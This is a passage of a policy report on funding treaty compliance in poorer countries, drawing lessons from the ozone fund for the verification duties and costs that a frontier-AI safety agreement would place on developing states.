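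A government or firm that pays part of the cost is less likely to accept equipment it does not need. The ozone fund's factory conversions support this argument, but the auxiliary seismic stations that broke down in poorer countries do not. A refrigerator firm benefits from its own spending, while the host of a seismic station spends mostly for the benefit of other treaty members.

DeSombre warns that governments expecting a fund to cover every extra cost may put off steps they would have taken anyway. Until July 1999, developing countries could legally increase their use of CFCs, knowing that the Fund would help them stop later. Heavy use in 1995–1997 also raised the level at which the treaty then froze their consumption. In 1999 Malaysia indicated that it would have to delay its planned phase-out unless it received more money.

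The Fund is preparing to try support that recipients must repay. According to the Multilateral Fund's *96th meeting of the Executive Committee concludes successfully* (2025), the committee approved preparations for pilot revolving funds in three countries to help equipment users save energy. A revolving fund lends money and uses the repayments to make new loans. This suits investments that lower electricity bills, but it would not work for a laboratory that earns nothing.

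### Predictable or voluntary money

The second Codex fund relied on donations and closed early, which is a strong argument for predictable funding. But the IAEA's technical cooperation fund, which is also voluntary, has filled up even when compulsory dues arrived late. A small office mainly needs to know early how much money it will receive, and the IAEA fund's agreed targets provide much of that certainty without a legal obligation. Voluntary contributions also make a treaty easier to join, since a government can ratify it without committing to pay.

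The case for voluntary funding is strongest when donors have their own reasons to value the programme, as they do with nuclear technology and inspections. Few finance ministries would be concerned if delegates from poorer states missed Codex meetings.

### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

The Multilateral Fund has one of the best assessments in the table, but the problem it addressed was manageable. DeSombre notes that the ozone-depleting chemicals were specific and artificial, that they had fewer uses than the causes of most environmental problems, and that scientists could settle the main uncertainties fairly soon. Only a few developing countries produced the chemicals, so most governments had no domestic producers to oppose a phase-out. The treaty duty was narrow and could be measured in tonnes.

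Adaptation has none of these advantages. Floods, heat and failed harvests affect nearly every part of a government's work, no substitute product removes the harm, and no single unit measures a country's success. The Green Climate Fund would still lack such a unit even if it copied the ozone committee's voting rules and payment terms exactly.

The ozone regime's supposed advantage of having substitutes available came partly from the treaty itself. DeSombre calls it a mistake to think that they were ready in advance. DuPont had stopped looking for new substitutes around the start of the 1980s and resumed in 1986, when governments were negotiating the Protocol. Competitively priced replacements for some uses appeared in 1988. Others cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, and firms would hardly have developed them without customers who had to buy them. The United States then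 taxed the old chemicals according to the harm each did, at a base rate of US$1.37 a pound in 1990, rising to US$5.35 by 1995.

The Montreal Protocol and rich countries' own laws spurred the development of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, much of it before the Multilateral Fund approved its first projects. The Fund then helped poorer countries buy technology that richer ones had already paid to develop. Where no such technology exists, even a well-designed fund is much less likely to succeed.

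### Easy promises or missing capacity?

An easy problem can also make compliance look better than it is. Chayes and Chayes, writing partly about the early years of the Montreal Protocol, argued that most treaty breaches are not deliberate. They distinguished a duty to refrain from a duty to act. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but reporting a country's CFC use takes officials, records and some cooperation from importers. Four years after governments signed the Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use. The treaty's experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

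Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, disputed this optimistic view three years later. They accepted that states mostly comply, with little enforcement, but thought this was because states choose treaties they can easily keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that switches to easier pieces after the school board cuts its rehearsals. The orchestra still makes few mistakes, so a board member concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the number of mistakes can't show whether rehearsals are worthwhile unless one also allows for the difficulty of the music.

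A treaty's difficulty can be measured by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so these treaties need stronger punishment. In one example, two countries each charge 100% tariffs and consider cutting them. A 5% cut holds if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%, because beyond that a country gains more by cheating once than it loses afterwards.

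Downs and colleagues counted the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties. They noted that most of the reductions in CFC emissions had come before the Protocol's ratification, and that economists had found its limits largely formalized cuts producers were already prepared to make. They also gave examples of breaches that weak capacity did not cause. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% bigger than announced, though both governments were clearly able to measure their ships.

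Lack of capacity still explains missing reports well, but it explains failures to make expensive changes less well. Under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe, the rules were clear and members had enough time, yet some exceeded their limits, and those with more capable governments did no better. This fits the argument about incentives, as does the illegal use of cheap CFC-11 in China.

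Chayes and Chayes anticipated part of the objection. They said that nobody could prove states are generally willing to comply, and treated this willingness as a useful working assumption. They also noted that members of the whaling convention had fully respected its quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Paris Agreement reporting, which gives the poorest members some discretion, has the same problem in a milder form.

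Whether the ozone treaty stayed shallow depends on the country and the date. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and the parties later replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996. For developing countries, whose CFC use was rising, depth means departing from that trend. DeSombre cites a campaign group's forecast that India and China alone would have accounted for a third of the world's CFC use by 2008. Reversing that growth was a large change, although cheaper substitutes would probably have slowed the growth anyway.

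The parties to the ozone treaty did not suspend a member's trading rights until 2025, although the treaty's limits had tightened and deeper duties might be expected to need more punishment. The Fund helps to explain this, because its grants help countries comply and stop if they break the rules. Suppose that complying costs a government 10, brings it benefits worth 4 and spares it a penalty worth 2. The cost exceeds the total gain of 6, so the government will break the rules. A grant of 5 that depends on compliance raises the gain to 11, which makes compliance the better choice without a larger penalty.

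The parties also combined help and pressure over missing data. In 1994 they decided that a developing country would lose its special treatment, including the later deadlines, if it did not submit baseline figures within a year of the committee approving its national programme. This penalty is fair only if the country has already had help with its first report.

### What studies of environmental aid found

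*Institutions for Environmental Aid* (1996), edited by Robert Keohane and Marc Levy, is the main comparative study. It covers the ozone fund, the GEF, World Bank lending for forests and for eastern Europe, the clean-up of the Rhine, and debt-for-nature swaps, in which a country receives debt relief in return for conservation. The contributors assessed whether each arrangement made governments more concerned about a problem, helped them reach and keep agreements, and built national capacity. According to the National Humanities Center's summary, there was some evidence of success, but conflicts of interest within and between states were often crippling. The arrangements that worked combined favourable interests with creative and dedicated leaders.

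These findings mean that formal rules deserve less credit, since neither interests nor leaders can be written into a fund's charter. Zhao and Ortolano's account of China's motives and Fairman and Ross's review of development aid are consistent with these findings.

Keohane is more hopeful in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Institutions*, arguing that such institutions, although hard to use well, have learned from the mistakes of other development organisations. The ozone fund supports this, since its committee closed several loopholes in the rules after countries had begun to use them. In 2000, DeSombre was less confident that the fund would succeed. China then made about 90% of the world's halons, and DeSombre feared that large developing countries might refuse to stop production or demand ever more money. This did not happen on the scale DeSombre feared, and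 developing countries largely met the 2010 deadline for CFCs.

### Separating the design from the problem

The best evidence about fund design comes from cases where the rules differed but the problem was similar, such as China before and after its sector agreements, Djibouti's two monitoring stations, and the Adaptation Fund compared with the Green Climate Fund. These comparisons all suggest that funding rules matter, though none is a proper experiment.

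The near-total phase-out of CFCs owes more to the nature of the problem, and to the regulation that created substitutes, than the Fund's supporters sometimes admit. The Fund did have to invent the agreements that tie payment to results, but it could do so only because a country's use of a chemical can be measured in tonnes. Adaptation has no such unit, and any target a fund invents for it will tempt weaker governments to choose the easiest version.

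ICF thought the Multilateral Fund's model might suit some other environmental treaties. The Fund's office grants are probably the easiest part to copy, because they depend least on the chemistry. An office needs a regular task and someone outside it who will notice if the task is not done. Climate reporting and nuclear safeguards already provide both.

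## What an AI safety agreement would ask of poorer states

No treaty yet obliges any state to show what it does with AI. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not said whether it would accept, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.

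Researchers have proposed ways for states to verify a much stricter agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the proposals start with compute, the computing power used to train and run these models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Inspectors can count chips, whereas a finished model is a file that somebody can copy.

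### Six ways to check a data centre

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say verifiers must confirm that a state's declared data centres are doing what the state says and that it has no undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, any one of which could verify compliance alone if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
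|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Each chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers rerun samples of the declared work and check that the total matches the power used | Research |
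| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden sites and projects | In use, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

The sensor layer relies on accounting for how chips are used. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose a banned training run needs at least 280,000. If inspectors can confirm that 700,000 chip-hours went to running an existing chatbot, the remaining 20,000 are too few for a violation. If they can confirm only 200,000, the operator could have hidden a banned run in the other 520,000.

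Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Slow connections would block the training of large models but still let models answer users' questions, because training requires chips to exchange far more data.

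*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. This is a problem for poorer states because the methods that work today need visas, escorts and officials who understand what the inspectors are looking at, while the automated methods that would spare a small office this work are mostly unfinished.

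### Following a chip from factory to data centre

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ways to check that chips exported from the United States stay where they should. The simplest is to trace a sample through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. The paper rates this method as not very effective because smugglers can forge documents.

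Inspection visits are rated as highly effective, but they can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. An inspector therefore has to check that the machines work, which takes more training than reading labels.

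A newer method estimates a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to answer a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Using several servers can narrow the area. The method is cheap, but it gives little information about a chip that is still in a crate, so customs officers would have to track chips in transit.

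In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a secure processor that could eventually be sealed in with each AI chip to make verifiable statements about what the chip had done. An international body would monitor the factories, keep a register of chips, chip plants and data centres, and examine perhaps one finished device in every 1,000. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 faulty devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The system would need testers and guards wherever companies make or assemble the devices.

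Checking a model's behaviour is a separate problem. A verifier has to confirm that the model under test is the one in use, and run the tests without stealing the model or revealing the questions. Scher and Thiergart expect basic tools for this fairly soon, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a powerful state, and they consider the science of such tests immature.

### The draft agreement of 2025

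Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the most detailed set of duties in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The ban would have stopped the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training used about four times the limit.

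Members would also have to declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the banned level of training.

| Duty in the draft | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Declare and consolidate all chip groups above the limit | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
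| Update the register | Every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
| Acknowledge another member's concern | 36 hours |
| Explain the matter | 5 days |
| Admit inspectors to a suspected site | 24 hours |

Every member would also need an agency that keeps in touch with AI researchers, penalises banned research and handles accidental discoveries securely. Each member would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

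A government as short of staff as Haiti's could not meet these deadlines. Cameroon took 15 years to replace its old safeguards protocol, even with outside help. The draft requires the members of its Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, to pay for the central budget. But its articles include no fund to help other members meet their own costs.

The 16-chip limit would also affect poorer countries sooner than it might seem. A university that put three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to declare them and accept monitoring. As chips get faster, fewer machines will be needed to exceed the limit.

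Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but most proposals share some of its duties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven included on-site inspectors, and seven included a register of chip locations. Only the 2025 draft required members to gather their chips into monitored facilities.

### Where the compute is

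Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. The estimate, published in October 2026 by an American research group, relies largely on customs records.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which measure the computing power of different chips in terms of the H100. If the same shares applied to that total, about 3 million would be outside the two leading countries. Most would be in rich states, but a small fraction of the 3 million could still train a dangerous model.

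Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An American company may therefore own the chips in a Malaysian data centre, while Malaysia controls the building, the power supply and the inspectors' visas.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the supply chain positions held by a country's firms with those located on its territory, across 47 countries and territories. Vietnamese firms hold one position, but Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Switzerland shows the reverse, with nine positions held by its firms and one on its territory. Territory matters more for an inspector, because a government can give access to a factory on its own soil whoever owns it.

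### Tasks for each kind of state

The table sorts the main tasks from the proposals by role. A country can have several roles at once.

| Role | Examples | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Makes or assembles chips | Taiwan, South Korea, Vietnam, Malaysia | Let inspectors watch production; record chips by serial number; vet factory staff |
| Hosts large data centres | United States, China, India, Malaysia | License operators; keep a chip register; admit and escort inspectors; share power data; report incidents |
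| Lies on the route of chip shipments | Singapore, Malaysia | Match customs records with other countries; check resellers; inspect warehouses; seize diverted chips |
| Has none of these | Tuvalu, Haiti, Benin | Pass a law; check imports of AI servers; follow local research; answer enquiries and incident alerts |

Malaysia would have to do almost everything in the table. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) shows that China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that only pass through a port. But a gap this large gives customs officers a reason to open some crates, and anyone with both sets of records could have found the gap without visiting a data centre.

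The size of an inspectorate depends mainly on whether an agreement calls for visits or a permanent presence. If a host has 12 declared sites and two officials visit each one four times a year for three days at a time, the visits take 288 working days, which two people could manage. Keeping one official at each site around the clock takes about five people per site, or 60 in all. The 2025 draft calls for continuous checks, and its designers expect inspectors to need lasting physical access at first, so an early agreement could require far more staff from a host than a later one.

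States without AI chips would have duties much like those of states with an IAEA small quantities protocol, which account for a few radiography cameras. Their chip registers would be empty, but someone would still have to know whether a new server had arrived. One person in an existing customs or telecommunications office could do most of this if the law required importers to report. Monitoring research would be harder, because a programmer can rent chips abroad without an import licence.

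These lists leave out mining. Liu and Turobov include the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bolivia, which supply minerals or have large reserves of them, but tracking starts at the chip factory under the verification proposals. Such countries may have some bargaining power but no particular verification task.

### Would a few powers be enough?

The argument for starting with very few states is that they control nearly everything inspectors would want to see. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating compute in fewer countries reduces the number of governments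 whose participation is crucial.

There are also political reasons to start with the United States and China. Hopes for any global approach depend on their cooperation, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with writers from both countries, accordingly focuses on what the two could verify together. Two governments can also change a rule faster than 190 can, which matters when the technology is changing quickly. Requiring every state to join at the start would probably leave many members with unfilled posts.

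The main objection is that AI development could shift to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. Companies could also move projects to those states, much as illegal foam makers took over from China's licensed CFC factories. The draft would deny chips to non-members, which resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban. That threat would worry a country planning data centres, but not one that has no use for the chips and could still host somebody else's.

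Chip diversion is a more immediate problem. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. These figures show that smuggling routes exist, but they overstate the problem for a treaty. The smugglers were evading American rules that China opposed, and China would have less reason to welcome them if it had joined an agreement. Still, a secret project run by anyone could use the same routes.

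The number of states that matter will also grow if training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 after one year and about 120 after four. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. The 2025 draft would ban research into more efficient training to try to stop these gains. Such a ban needs cooperation wherever skilled researchers live, including countries with very few chips.

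Supporters of wider participation also object to who makes the decisions. Under the draft, the two Council members could each veto decisions, other states would join discussions by invitation, and the Council could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. The draft also allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities in any country, member or not, that pursues superintelligence. A poorer state could therefore be attacked under rules it had no vote on. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, because of the two powers' influence, the benefits of membership and, if necessary, sanctions. Poorer states might sign for these reasons, but they would find unwelcome decisions harder to accept without equal votes like those in the ozone fund.

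The case for starting small is convincing for the first few years. An initial agreement would need the two powers, the chip-making places and the main hosts and transit countries, so Malaysia and Vietnam would matter before Benin or Tuvalu. The other states would still need to prepare before inspectors need them, because offices can take as long to build as they did in Cameroon, and a problem that involves 10,000 chips today could involve only 120 in four years. Naming a contact and recording server imports would be reasonable early duties for every member.

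### Who can test a model

Some proposals would give a central role to national AI safety institutes, which are government teams that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of these institutes would audit models, security and company management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper lists institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, all of which are rich.

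Kenya and India are the best-known exceptions. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of institutes in November 2024, and in January 2025 India announced an institute that works through universities and research centres. China also formed an association of its own institutions in 2025, but here it counts as a leading power.

In a joint exercise published in 2025, teams from Kenya and other network members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. They found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the automated graders' judgements. This useful work needed native speakers more than expensive chips. Because it was a joint exercise, it does not show what the Kenyan team could do alone.

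Testing whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks takes specialists, secure computers and often access that only the developer can grant. Scholefield and colleagues note that even the UK's well-funded institute has cautioned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Kenyan testers can discover that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili, which a team in London might miss. But they would have to rely on the developer, or on a foreign government with better access, to find out whether the company has since replaced the model they tested.

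## Money on offer for AI capacity, and what a verification fund would pay for

Since 2025 the UN and others have proposed several ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. Most of this money would help people use existing AI systems or build their own. Very little would help governments check what others are doing with AI, which a safety agreement would need them to do. Kenyan testers can check how a chatbot behaves in Kiswahili, but few poorer governments could do even that without help.

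### The Global Fund for AI

In 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out how it could work in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that train the leading models (tier 4). The fund would start with US$1–3 billion and try to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. Each country would get a basic level of skills, computing power, data and ready-made models, and would write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

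If the fund raised US$3 billion and spent it over four years in the 76 or so least developed and small island states, each would receive about US$10 million a year. That is a hundred times the average ozone office grant. At US$1 billion, each would receive about US$3.3 million a year.

The money would come from voluntary contributions, mainly from governments and philanthropists. The report also suggests that technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would guide spending, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. The report does not specify how many seats or votes each group would have.

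Guterres told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the fund's target was US$3 billion, according to UN India, but named no contributors. In July the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, was still asking governments to establish the fund (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). In late November it was still a proposal (allAfrica, 2026). Large announcements in this field do not always lead to spending. In 2025 an African summit resolved to create a US$60 billion AI fund, and the UN report warned that several such announcements had not identified where the money would come from.

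The fund's proposed rules suit buying equipment better than paying staff. The report says the fund could be time-limited, with an exit strategy, so support for a new office might end just as its staff became useful. It also favours paying for results, and suggests doing so for the development of national strategies. A strategy is easy to produce, like the laws and agencies that counted as results in World Bank lending. The report praises a German training programme because over 87% of its graduates had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. That is a good result for a course, but it doesn't show that anyone in those countries can test a model.

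The report proposes no money for verifying an agreement. Some of the spending it does propose would help indirectly, because a country with a national AI centre would have people who could learn to do inspections.

### Training centres and the Bridgetown summit

The UN also invited governments to open AI training centres and link them in a network that would share courses, computing power and expertise. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute (Karim 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). Contributions in kind are quick to arrange, but the contributor decides what to offer.

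China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists among China's contributions to global governance. The proposal did not settle who would pay for the organisation or how its members would vote, so it is hard to say whether it would compete with the UN fund or be another channel for the same work.

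At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and urged governments to develop it within a year. According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could carry out the measures.

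Low-income countries have only six teams for responding to incidents such as cybersecurity breaches, while high-income countries have 500, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and governments would use it to develop their own safety arrangements. The summit's organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda.

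The summit's participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Governments, businesses and philanthropists would fund the pools together, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit closed with a call for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, but Xinhua's account includes no sums.

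| Proposal | Source of money | Who decides | Using, building or checking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Voluntary: governments, philanthropists, possibly companies | Steering committee; votes not settled | Using and building |
| UN network of centres | Contributions in kind | Each contributor | Mostly using |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
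| Regional chip pools | Governments, businesses, philanthropists | Not settled | Using and building |
| UN risk framework | Not settled | UN member states | Checking |

The only proposal in the table that is mainly about checking AI has no identified source of funding. Developing countries have asked for this kind of help. The South Centre wants them to be able to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems" and calls for auditable results. Its aim is for countries to direct AI towards their own development, which requires different skills from verifying a treaty. For example, knowing how to test a medical chatbot in Hausa doesn't necessarily equip someone to find out whether a developer is hiding a training run in a data centre.

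### Access to AI as a reason to join

Poorer states may have little reason to accept inspections for a danger they did not create. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines how access to AI could persuade them. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Leading states could share the means to develop AI, such as chips and training, give access to finished systems, or share the profits.

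All states may gain if everyone follows common safety rules, but a single state may gain more by ignoring them, for example by attracting companies that want to avoid oversight. A government has less reason to break the rules if doing so would end its access to AI. Dennis and colleagues compare this conditional access with Atoms for Peace, which also combined help with limits on dangerous uses. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly suggested that members of an international body would receive safe AI technology in return for accepting stricter rules.

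Access works as an incentive only if members value it and non-members cannot get it elsewhere. Leading states probably could not withhold much. Dennis and colleagues noted that most of the world could already download free models close to the best available, and that prices were falling quickly. Price was still a barrier in early 2025, when a month of moderate use of a leading model cost about US$18, or roughly 17% of average monthly income in Ethiopia. But a subsidy becomes a weaker incentive as prices fall.

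Trade restrictions would be a harsher incentive. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Robert Trager and others under which an international body would certify states that enforce agreed AI standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban does for the products it covers. Without help beforehand, the plan would most hurt countries that wanted to comply but lacked the staff to become certified.

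What the richer states get in return also matters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that many agreements are deals, such as the biodiversity treaties, where developing countries control genetic resources that others want. Malaysia could bargain similarly because inspectors need access to its territory. Benin has much less to offer now, but its position would improve if training a dangerous model came to require only a few hundred chips, which could be anywhere.

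Recipients have reasons to distrust such a deal. A government might come to rely on a foreign model in its hospitals and tax offices, and the supplier could then threaten to withdraw it over an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues also doubt that leading states would keep their promises, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, want the G7 to give enforceable guarantees of lasting access to computing power and models. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at Bridgetown that a buyer must also be able to shut off a foreign model in an emergency.

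### Whether sharing AI also spreads the danger

The main objection to benefit sharing is that an AI system that helps a clinic can also help a terrorist. Dennis and colleagues accept that wider access would give more people the means to misuse AI, and that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Having more developers could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that international coordination may become harder as more states acquire computing power, and that policymakers might reasonably prefer to keep computing power in countries able to prevent its misuse.

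A regional pool of 1,000 H100 chips would reach the 2025 draft agreement's training limit in about 12 days if the work divides evenly. The chips would cost about US$31 million at the 2025 price, about 1% of the Global Fund's target.

One way to limit misuse is to share access to AI models instead of chips. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a user who keeps making them. Dennis and colleagues favour controlled access where the risks are high, but it leaves recipients dependent on a foreign company. They also suggest starting with narrow applications for health or farming, which are harder to misuse, and with basic digital infrastructure.

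Another reply is to share chips but monitor them. The operator of a shared pool could classify customers' work and look for large training jobs. The pool would also be a good place to train inspectors, because its host would have to keep a chip register and explain its records to visitors. The same funding would support local researchers and give the region its first practice in verification. But the original grant would have to require the monitoring, because users would probably resist it if it were added later.

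Withholding chips may only delay the spread of dangerous AI models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that, as training becomes more efficient, more people will be able to reproduce such models with less computing power. The delay may still be valuable if governments use it to prepare, for example by training inspectors.

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the two sides by combining technology transfer and profit redistribution with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The risk depends largely on what donors share. The main concern is chips and downloadable frontier models, much as fuel-cycle help was in nuclear aid. Teaching a customs officer to recognise an AI server adds almost no danger. An inspector who learns how operators hide training runs could help an operator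 hide one, but that is a reason to vet inspectors, as the bodies overseeing the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties must. A verification fund therefore doesn't have to wait for governments to settle the argument over sharing chips.

### An illustrative budget

No published estimate covers the cost of helping poorer states take part in verifying an AI agreement. The figures below are this report's own calculations, based mostly on grants and costs from older treaties.

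| Item | Assumed cost per year (US$) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| National office | 100,000 | Average ozone office grant |
| Two training trips for each state | 16,000 | First Codex Trust Fund's limit of US$8,000 per delegate |
| One inspector employed by a host state | 60,000 | Smallest ozone office grant |
| Equipment at one data centre | 350,000 | Middle of the five-year cost range for an on-site gas-monitoring station |
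| One regional laboratory | 3,100,000 | One of UNEP's five regional ozone teams, plus 64 H100 chips replaced every four years |

The equipment cost is the least certain figure, because most devices for monitoring data centres are still at the research stage. A gas instrument is at least comparable, since it also sits in a remote building, needs calibration and sends data abroad.

The budget assumes that five of the funded states each host 12 declared data centres and each laboratory serves up to 30 states. Each host then needs two inspectors for quarterly visits, or 60 for a constant presence at every site. The first column represents a small agreement that funds only a few host and transit countries. The second covers about as many states as there are least developed and small island states, and the third as many as the Multilateral Fund has supported.

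| Yearly cost (US$ million) | 15 states | 76 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| National offices and training trips | 1.7 | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| Visiting inspectors | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Equipment at 60 data centres | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Regional laboratories | 3.1 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| **Total** | **26.4** | **39.7** | **53.8** |
| Total with inspectors always on site | 43.8 | 57.1 | 71.2 |

Equipment is the largest cost in every column, but its share falls from 80% of the total with 15 states to 39% with 144. Equipping one data centre costs as much as three national offices and their training trips. A state without any data centres adds only about US$220,000 a year, including its share of a laboratory. The budget therefore depends much more on the number of monitored sites than on the number of members, and cost is a weak argument for leaving out countries like Benin.

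The total for 144 states would be about US$96 million if the equipment cost three times as much, and about US$40 million if it cost a third as much. At the lower price, national offices would be the largest item.

Data centre operators could also pay for the equipment themselves as a condition of their licences. For a site with 1,000 H100 chips, this would cost US$350,000 a year, about 1% of the price of the chips. The fund would then need only US$32.8 million for 144 states, nearly all of it for offices and laboratories. Charging operators seems fairer than asking donors to equip data centres that often belong to large American companies.

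The fund should pay visiting inspectors well. Anyone who can audit a data centre can probably get a job running one, so an inspector on a low salary may not stay. Doubling salaries would add only US$0.6 million a year under the visiting system, but US$18 million a year if inspectors had to be on site all the time.

Even the largest total in the table is about half of the test-ban organisation's yearly budget. Four years of visits and offices for 144 states would cost about US$215 million, or 7% of the Global Fund's target. The table leaves out the international body's own inspectors, the research needed to finish the monitoring devices, and tests of frontier models, which need specialists and the developers' cooperation. Any of these could cost more than everything in the table.

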